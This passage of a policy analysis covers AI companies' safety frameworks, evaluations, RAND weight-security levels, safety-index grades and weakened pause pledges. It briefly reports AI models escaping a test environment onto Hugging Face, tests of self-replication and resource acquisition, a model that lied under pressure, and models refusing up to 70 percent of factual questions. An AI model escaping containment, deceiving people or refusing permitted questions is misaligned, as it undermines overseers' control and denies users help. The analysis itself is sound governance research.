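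SB 53 encourages this split because it fines a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework but sets no minimum strength for the promises in it. Every specific promise adds legal risk, and a company can reduce that risk by making the binding document vague and keeping its ambitious promises elsewhere. Two months later, SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because the promise was in its voluntary policy.

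Anthropic's separate document is not necessarily a loss for safety. If Anthropic had submitted its voluntary policy as the binding one, its lawyers might have insisted on weakening it. The compliance framework also explicitly covers sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and Anthropic dropped the promise openly, with a long explanation. Still, the case suggests that the law has secured the parts of the template that burden companies least. It requires publication, but a company can put its promise to stop in a document the law doesn't cover, or make no such promise.

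Even the binding part is hard to enforce. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. Illinois has since approved a law that requires outside evaluations. Developers sell the same models in every state, so an evaluation for Illinois would also produce evidence about the models that Californians use. A draft federal bill from June 2026 builds on the same kind of framework as the state laws but would override state rules on AI development for three years.

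## Evaluations and security: practices outsiders can and cannot see

A company can copy only the practices it can see. If AI companies follow each other, dangerous-capability evaluations should spread more easily than security for model weights, because developers publish evaluation results while weight security stays mostly hidden.

### Who tested first and who followed

In March 2023 OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that described tests for dangerous abilities. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources. Other developers later published their own test results.

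| Practice | First | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Published results of dangerous-capability evaluations | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, March 2024; Meta, July 2024; Amazon, December 2024; xAI, August 2025 |
| Agreement to let the US government test new models | OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Google, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 |
| Filters against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, by August 2025 |

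OpenAI's closest rivals took a year to publish comparable results, and xAI took almost two and a half years. Part of the delay is the time between major models, since companies usually publish test results with a release. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) also gave companies a reason to follow, apart from OpenAI's example. Fifteen companies signed them, promising to test models, internally and with outsiders, for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. Every company in the first row had signed except xAI, which was the youngest company and the slowest to publish.

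Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing more than a year after OpenAI and Anthropic did. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* links the push for oversight to alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A common shock thus seems to have led the three companies to agree when the example of OpenAI and Anthropic had not, although the government may not have pressed them earlier.

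The filters spread fastest. These programs, called classifiers, monitor conversations with a model and block help with biological weapons. Within about three months of Anthropic's announcement, the other three companies also said their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities and that the companies had safeguards in place. Anthropic's example may have made it awkward to release such a model without a filter. But the companies' models were about equally strong, and several of their safety frameworks set nearly the same threshold for how much a model could help novices, so the models would have reached it around the same time anyway.

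OpenAI and Anthropic went further in August 2025, when each published the results of running its own safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes. Each company can learn from such an exchange how the other tests models, which it cannot learn from a published score. But these tests measured how the models behave rather than whether they could help someone build a weapon, and neither company could delay the other's release.

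Companies have mostly copied the cheaper tests. By June 2026, none of the nine developers graded by the Future of Life Institute had run a novice trial on the flagship model the institute examined. Almost none had obtained an independent review of its evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both offered to pay outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using the model widely before outside testing ended. Testing before release does little against harm that starts inside the company, as when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face.

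### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, sets out five levels of weight security, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at random | Weights stay on servers; staff log in with hardware keys; outsiders review security |
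| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network except when serving users; eight independent layers |

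RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at the leading AI companies. They largely agreed on the first two security levels but disagreed increasingly about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

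Companies have disclosed which attackers they aim to stop but have seldom offered proof that they can. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's list of attackers that its current standard should resist, which includes criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use untargeted techniques, but not states that develop new attacks for a particular target. Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level for each of its capability thresholds, up to SL4. According to the 2025 blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect future models against states, but it had no credible plan for doing so in time.

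Another blog post, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, gives an outsider's estimate that the leading companies are at roughly SL3. The post also cites a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited launch. Unauthorized use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, but someone trying to steal weights could also try to get in through a supplier.

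Companies can't easily learn from each other's failures either. RAND counts one known leak of a leading model's weights, or arguably two, and both became known because the files appeared in public. A state that stole weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, so a company that waits to see whether weaker defenses hurt its rivals may never find out.

### Why one company cannot reach SL5 alone

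RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and expected companies to need help from the national security community to achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what it would take. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. Under the draft, the network on which a company develops its models would be disconnected from the internet. The model weights would sit in enclosed systems, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

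A company also depends on its suppliers for the chips it needs. Current AI chips don't fully protect the weights from the computer that controls them, and their makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. New security features take chipmakers years to develop. A company can interview and monitor employees, but it can't vet them as thoroughly as a government clearance process can. Thiergart and colleagues suspect that adequate vetting may require classified contracts or new legislation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the RAND levels, proposes a national effort.

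Even with the cooperation of suppliers and the government, a company that adopted SL5 alone would make its researchers slower than its competitors'. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a nonprofit task force that wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. About 100 specialists, including security engineers from the leading AI companies, work on the technical side. This helps with the volunteer's dilemma because no company has to design everything itself. But activating SL5 before competitors do would still put a company at a disadvantage, so companies may well fund the preparations together and then all wait.

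Protecting the weights may also not be enough. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a similar scale for research know-how, some of which an employee can pass on in a short conversation.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared testing and weight security across the companies that had signed the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and searched each company's own publications through the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned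 a point only if it had published evidence, so it could score zero on an indicator because it lacked the practice or because it hadn't disclosed it.

Overall scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI and averaged about 53 percent. The table gives average scores for four of the commitments and separates the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) from the other ten companies.

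| Commitment | All sixteen | Forum members | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 44% | 0% |

Weight security scored lowest, as one would expect if companies copy the practices they can see, but testing did not score well either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every kind of danger listed in the commitments. By contrast, all sixteen companies had reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models.

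Eleven companies scored zero for weight security. Wang and colleagues note that some of them hardly develop models of their own. Meta and Stability AI had released the weights of their main models, so they had little to guard except unreleased models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the highest score, 67 percent. Only Anthropic disclosed a program against insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. Each indicator was met by at least one company, so the researchers conclude that the others could disclose more without giving up security.

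The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, and those that signed that September scored 42.5 percent. The later signers look like the hospitals that adopted quality management late and mainly for approval. But Wang and colleagues think the commitments suited the first group's business better. They also lack data on what the companies did before they signed, so they can't say how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior.

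### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and organized it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, gave each company a grade in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

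| Company | Overall (maximum 4.3) | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
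| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The "risk assessment" column covers evaluations and outside testing. Three companies are close together at the top, Meta follows some way behind, and the rest have published almost nothing that the reviewers could assess. The leaders' test reports have been public for years, so visibility alone has not been enough to get Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek to follow. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best score in every domain. By summer, OpenAI had passed Anthropic in risk assessment because of its broader tests and more varied outside testers.

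Small grade changes between editions mean little. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the institute calls it a C+ in one place and a C in another. The institute had also added two indicators on current harms and one reviewer. xAI's fall from D to F is larger, but xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey, which may explain part of the fall.

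The reviewers weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far they disagreed. The index also gives companies credit for some things only loosely related to safe conduct, such as endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organized. Most importantly, the institute relies on what companies disclose and assumes that official reports are true. It acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights. A company might therefore get credit for publishing another test report but would get none for improving its defenses.

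### Why security seems to lag behind testing

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclose, and details of a company's defenses would help attackers far more than most test reports would. Their scores therefore can't show that companies' security is worse than their testing. METR found that almost every published safety framework covers the security of model weights, but a company can copy a rival's promise to protect weights without knowing how the rival protects them.

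Companies' actual security may even be better than their testing. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and a thief who gets the weights gets the benefit of that spending. A company therefore has a commercial reason to protect its weights even if outsiders can't see whether it does, while an evaluation may only give it a reason to delay a release. But the company's own loss is only part of the harm a theft could do. A commercial motive should produce defenses against criminals and competitors, though it is less likely to justify the expense of stopping a determined state, and the companies' stated security goals mostly stop at about the same point.

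The difficulty of strong security could explain this too. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more sacrifices in productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Companies would then adopt easy tests and moderate security and stop there, even if they never copied each other. If security lags because outsiders can't see it, companies should improve it once they can reliably learn how secure their rivals are. If it lags because it is difficult, such information would change little, or might even reassure a company that its rivals are no better. Nobody has yet compared the companies' security closely enough to tell which explanation is right.

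### How outsiders could see more

By stating which of RAND's security levels it meets, such as SL3, a company can tell its rivals how strict its defenses are without revealing where to attack. If someone checks the claim, it would be more informative than a yes-or-no answer, just as giving the number of weeks spent on testing is more informative than saying that testing took place. Auditors could build on existing standards. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes how RAND links its levels to US government security standards, including one that contractors who handle sensitive government information already have to meet.

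Government testing bodies could examine both practices. They already receive models from several competitors, so they can run the same test on each and notice when a company has barely tried to bring out its model's abilities. They could also employ people with security clearances, who know more about state hackers than any company does. But like private testers, they mostly depend on the companies' goodwill for access.

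The Frontier Model Forum could let members compare defenses in private. Its members did better on every commitment in the table above, but they are also the largest developers, so the comparison is weak evidence of the Forum's influence. All sixteen companies also belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that it passed on information about risks. Because joining a group is easier than telling it about one's weaknesses, an association of AI companies would probably need powers like those of INPO in the nuclear industry to learn what its members would rather hide.

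Outside reviewers can also check a company's claims without publishing everything they see, as METR did when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure to balance openness against the need to protect dangerous information and trade secrets. Navaie found that none of the ten AI safety papers in a pilot sample cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even researchers, who have far less to hide than security teams, rarely check each other's work. Navaie describes adopting stricter rules as a coordination problem, because whoever goes first is at a disadvantage. Hardware might eventually reduce the need to trust such claims. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that special devices that hold a model's weights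 could let countries verify each other's commitments about who has access to it.

Publishing a low security grade could do harm by telling thieves which company to attack. Reviewers could instead give the full results to the company and a regulator, and tell rivals and customers only whether the company meets a given security level. Companies with strong defenses would have the most reason to volunteer for review, and once several had done so, rivals and governments could suspect that a company that refused had weak defenses.

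## Weakened pledges and pledges that depend on competitors

Outsiders can more easily see changes to a company's published promises than its actual defenses, which they rarely see. Between October 2024 and April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all revised what they promise to do when a model becomes too dangerous for their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reported in its summer 2026 index that all four had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", and that some of them cited competitors. One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. If companies adopt a practice partly because others have, they might also abandon it together, as the radio stations did with Easy Listening.

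### Six revisions in eighteen months

When METR introduced safety frameworks in 2023, it suggested that companies leave themselves some flexibility to depart from their commitments if competitors rushed ahead. It said that a company using this flexibility should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception of this kind. It covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. A year later, Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but promised to press the US government to regulate.

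| Date | Company | Terms of the new document | Does it cite rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Yes |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards | Yes |
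| February 2026 | Anthropic | It no longer promises to pause on its own | Yes |
| April 7, 2026 | Meta | Weaker on pausing, according to the index reviewers | Unclear |
| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind | It judges acceptable risk partly by other companies' models | Yes |

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI's clause requires that the adjustment not increase the overall risk of severe harm, that OpenAI acknowledge it publicly, and that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. The last condition limits how far the clause can lower safety standards across the industry. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards but keeps them stronger than a careless rival's, the rival cannot use OpenAI's change to justify relaxing further. OpenAI's framework also still calls for halting development at its highest danger level.

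Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. It reasons that if those models are equally capable and poorly guarded, its own release probably adds little risk. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for instance if that security matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar abilities. The framework doesn't specify which models. Using the best-protected one as the benchmark would raise security across the industry, but if Google DeepMind chose the worst-protected one, a single careless company could lower the standard for everybody.

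The same document also raised a standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, notes that Google DeepMind now recommends protection against insiders and well-funded criminals for models that people could misuse, and concludes that the framework improved overall. Meta is the hardest case to judge. The index reviewers found that it had backslid on pausing and narrowed the range of risks it covers, but the institute quotes no clause from Meta that, like OpenAI's, refers to competitors.

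Google DeepMind and Meta may not have been following Anthropic when they published new frameworks six to eight weeks after it dropped its promise to pause. Google DeepMind (2025) had made its protocols depend on other companies more than a year earlier, two months before OpenAI added its clause. American and European legal deadlines were also approaching that spring, which gave companies another reason to revise their frameworks. OpenAI is the best test of whether Anthropic's change prompted others to change theirs, since it is Anthropic's closest competitor. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025, and xAI's from August 2025.

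The evidence for contagion is therefore weak so far. More likely, the companies share a problem and had all heard the same suggestion from METR in 2023. They name competitors as the reason, which fits a practice whose benefit depends on how many others adopt it, but competition is also a more respectable excuse than cost. The finding about the four companies also needs some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

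### What Anthropic promises regardless of its rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security against leading state hackers, roughly RAND's SL4, now appears only on the industry list.

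Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps this division. Anthropic promises on its own to keep at least its current protections against people trying to use its models to make biological or chemical weapons. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports will include models that only its staff use if these are significantly more dangerous than the models already covered. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them, but it doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

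Most of these promises take staff time and cause some embarrassment, but they wouldn't delay a model for long. The promises that could cause a long delay are in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
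| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

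The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress, plausibly because of automated research, has become twice as fast as both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. This may be a sensible way to detect runaway acceleration, but it means AI could do much of the research before either promise to delay takes effect.

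Anthropic also clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. But unlike a commitment, that freedom doesn't let other companies count on a pause in advance.

### Three companies that wait for each other's proof

Pledges that depend on competitors are fragile. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all follow the same rule: use strong safeguards if both rivals verifiably have them, and weak ones otherwise. None of them has reason to change if all three have strong safeguards and can prove it, or if all three have weak ones. Each company has an adoption threshold of two, so if one moved to strong safeguards alone, neither rival would follow.

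Now suppose all three are strong, but in one quarter an auditor is late and Anthropic can't verify Google DeepMind's safeguards. In the next quarter the auditor delivers a good report.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak, because it doubts Google DeepMind | Strong | Strong |
| 2 | Strong, because both rivals were strong | Weak, because Anthropic was weak | Weak, because Anthropic was weak |
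| 3 | Weak | Weak | Weak |

A mistaken doubt that lasted only one quarter has moved all three companies to weak safeguards, and no later good report can bring them back. The three companies make six checks on one another each quarter. If each check succeeds 90 percent of the time, all six succeed in only 53 percent of quarters, and strong safeguards have an 8 percent chance of lasting a whole year. If each check succeeds 99 percent of the time, the one-year chance is 79 percent, but it falls to 30 percent with six companies, which make 30 checks a quarter.

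The result depends on what a company does when it is unsure about its rivals. Under the rule "strong unless I can prove that a rival is weak", the late auditor would have changed nothing. Williams and Freund describe the revision of Anthropic's policy as a change in this default. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and would lower it only if competitors lacked similar measures. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most for weight security, because companies know almost nothing about each other's. The old default would therefore keep a company's weight security strong, while the new one keeps it at the lower level. But the old default also rewards a rival that hides its weak safeguards, because the others keep their strong ones.

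Anthropic's actual rule is more robust than the one in the example. It excludes companies that are nowhere near a highly capable model, so one careless start-up can't undo the strong outcome. If Anthropic can't verify its rivals, it falls back to its current protections and public reports rather than to no safeguards. Anthropic can also copy a good safeguard from one competitor without waiting for the rest. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same rule, improvements that are easy to adopt would spread among the three companies even while they distrusted each other.

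Safeguards that take a long time to build would spread only if one company had a long enough lead to finish them or all the companies could prove that their safeguards were strong. Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead and needs nine months to secure a highly capable model. It would take the nine months and still be three months ahead, which may or may not be the "significant lead" that its rule requires. If it needed eighteen months, its rivals would catch up first, and unless they could all show strong safeguards, the rule would no longer require Anthropic to wait. If three companies are level and can't verify each other's safeguards, the rule doesn't require any of them to go first.

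### The case for dropping the promise to pause alone

Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

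In Gan's race model, a company that slows down alone also slows the other two and makes a catastrophe less likely. But the model's companies are all equally careful, so it leaves out the danger Anthropic describes, that the most careful company drops out and leaves less careful ones in the race. Which effect is larger depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how much its research helps them, and nobody has measured either.

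Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, adds a practical argument. Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within about two years. The old policy, as people in the company generally understood it, would then have required protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve this so quickly except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar to a pause. He doesn't think this would be a good idea for Anthropic on the merits.

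The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that its models had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. Some evidence suggests that this pressure was real. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published the new policy, which has no such threshold. Anthropic had to make a close call about its own model when one answer would have cost it far more, though this doesn't show that its judgment was wrong.

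Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build better filters against biological misuse than it otherwise would have, by giving a common goal to many departments with other priorities. But the requirements for later models were so far out of reach that nobody could plan for them. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The filters also show that a unilateral promise backed by a commitment to delay can change what a company does, though Anthropic's new goals no longer include that commitment. Karnofsky calls it an open question whether the new goals will be as powerful.

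Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had. It could keep its promise and pause when it couldn't meet its own requirements. It could keep the promise but use the exception for competitors, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't keep.

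### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change and still have several concerns. Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so others might treat its revision as permission to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Karnofsky replies that a promise to pause unilaterally is not worth preserving at any company, and that he would rather drop it sooner than later. He hopes other companies will copy the risk reports and compete on their quality. In March 2026, according to Williams and Freund, no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The reports would probably spread too if other companies copied everything Anthropic did, but the objection is correct if they copy only the part that saves them money.

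Karnofsky no longer expects companies to compete over the wording of their policies. He thinks some companies will do good things because they employ people who believe in the policy, and that the others will then match whatever outsiders can see. He concedes that the text doesn't prevent a company from publishing an empty report. His theory relies on critics who can tell a good report from a bad one and on outsiders seeing enough of the practice, so it should work better for test results than for weight security.

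Another objection concerns trust. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way, although the exception for competitors had always made it conditional. Karnofsky wishes the first policy had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, but says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the frameworks. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, since the revision took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it took that long because of internal friction or because Anthropic waited until the promise became inconvenient.

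Losing trust matters more for promises that depend on competitors than for other promises. Anthropic wants its rivals to believe that it will protect its models strongly if they protect theirs. If OpenAI thinks Anthropic would rewrite the rule once it became expensive to follow, OpenAI gains nothing by meeting the condition. In the three-company example, doubt about a rival's future conduct would undo the strong outcome just as doubt about its present safeguards would.

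The condition may also be impossible to meet. In the appendix, Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgment. Karnofsky agrees that it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, or even how capable their internal models are. He therefore opposes a rule that would make Anthropic pause whenever it lacked evidence about rivals, because it could then have to stop at great cost when nobody thought that was a good idea. He regards the appendix as a signal of intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem, and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

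This answer concedes most of the objection. A commitment that takes effect only with strong evidence about every relevant competitor will rarely take effect while companies hide the information that evidence would require. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic found a way to rule out catastrophic harm from misaligned models, it would publish the evidence or offer to show it to rivals in private. He suggests that the commitments could have real force if all companies did the same. An outside body that can inspect all the companies would do more, because rivals would not have to rely on evidence that each company selects about itself. Anthropic expects that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough.

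Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic gave up a way to warn the world. They think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted governments to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway will not have the same effect. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate, a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and hire people. He thinks the company in the lead can most credibly propose a mutual slowdown. But he expects some companies close behind the leaders to see a pause as an opportunity, so he doesn't think the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would rather slow down. If he is right, no conditional promise would win those companies over, and only a law could bind them. Williams and Freund think this logic means Anthropic should campaign harder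 for strict regulation.

They also propose promises that Anthropic could have kept at little cost whatever its rivals did, such as setting a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or requiring its board to approve every release above a certain level of ability. In the threshold models, such measures have a cost *c* but almost no *d*, since they lose no customers to competitors. Anthropic's argument about collective action explains why it dropped the promise to pause, but not why it left these out.

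### Conduct that departs from the rules

Companies can also keep a rule but fail to follow it. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four cases in which it had, or might have, fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, updated a test without updating the policy, and failed to design tests in one area with the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work, and dropped the fixed safety margin, because the science didn't support such precise predictions.

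Other cases became public because outsiders noticed them. In August 2025 xAI promised to release only models that lied less than half the time on a test of whether they lie under pressure. That month it released a coding model that exceeded this limit, arguing that people would not use it as a general assistant. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety, saying that the early release was experimental.

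In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, an ability this model had not demonstrated. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

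A report that comes three weeks late is less serious than a missing safeguard, but in all three disputes the company replied that the rule did not cover the release. Vague wording makes this reply easy, and xAI's case shows that even a numerical limit doesn't prevent it. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI has no procedure connecting its thresholds to release decisions, and the institute's reviewers called the thresholds effectively non-binding. To fine a company under SB 53, California's attorney general would first have to show that the company's reading of the rule is wrong.

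Nothing in these cases suggests that one company broke its rules because another had. But if xAI exceeds its limit and no harm follows, its staff may gradually find further exceptions easier to approve, and so may other companies that watched.

### Learning or drift

Sociologists call this process the normalization of deviance. Diane Vaughan developed the concept in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986. NASA's engineers had seen for years that hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each flight that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable, until managers expected engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. The people who approved the launch followed the procedures and believed they were right.

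Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are exposed to the same process. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, organizations that keep warnings from decision-makers, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. Each of their three cases illustrates some of these mechanisms. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators had grown used to improvising around small faults that nobody analyzed. Boeing gave a flight control system in its 737 MAX more and more authority while the system relied on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

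Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at AI companies. Safety tests can delay a product, each model released without a disaster lowers the safety standard for the next, safety researchers have resigned in protest over the priority given to products, and the companies write and enforce their own frameworks. Barkett and colleagues also argue that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift, because the drift happens in how people interpret the results. A regulator that only checks whether a company followed its framework would miss this drift.

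The evidence is much weaker than the argument. The three organizations are in the paper because they had disasters, so we can't tell from them how many others drifted the same way without one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and that resignations and rewritten policies would look the same if companies were learning under difficult conditions. They propose a partial test. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information. If it is drifting, they should follow competitors' moves, its rules should become more permissive, and its clauses about competitors should become more entrenched.

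Anthropic's changelog is detailed enough for a rough attempt.

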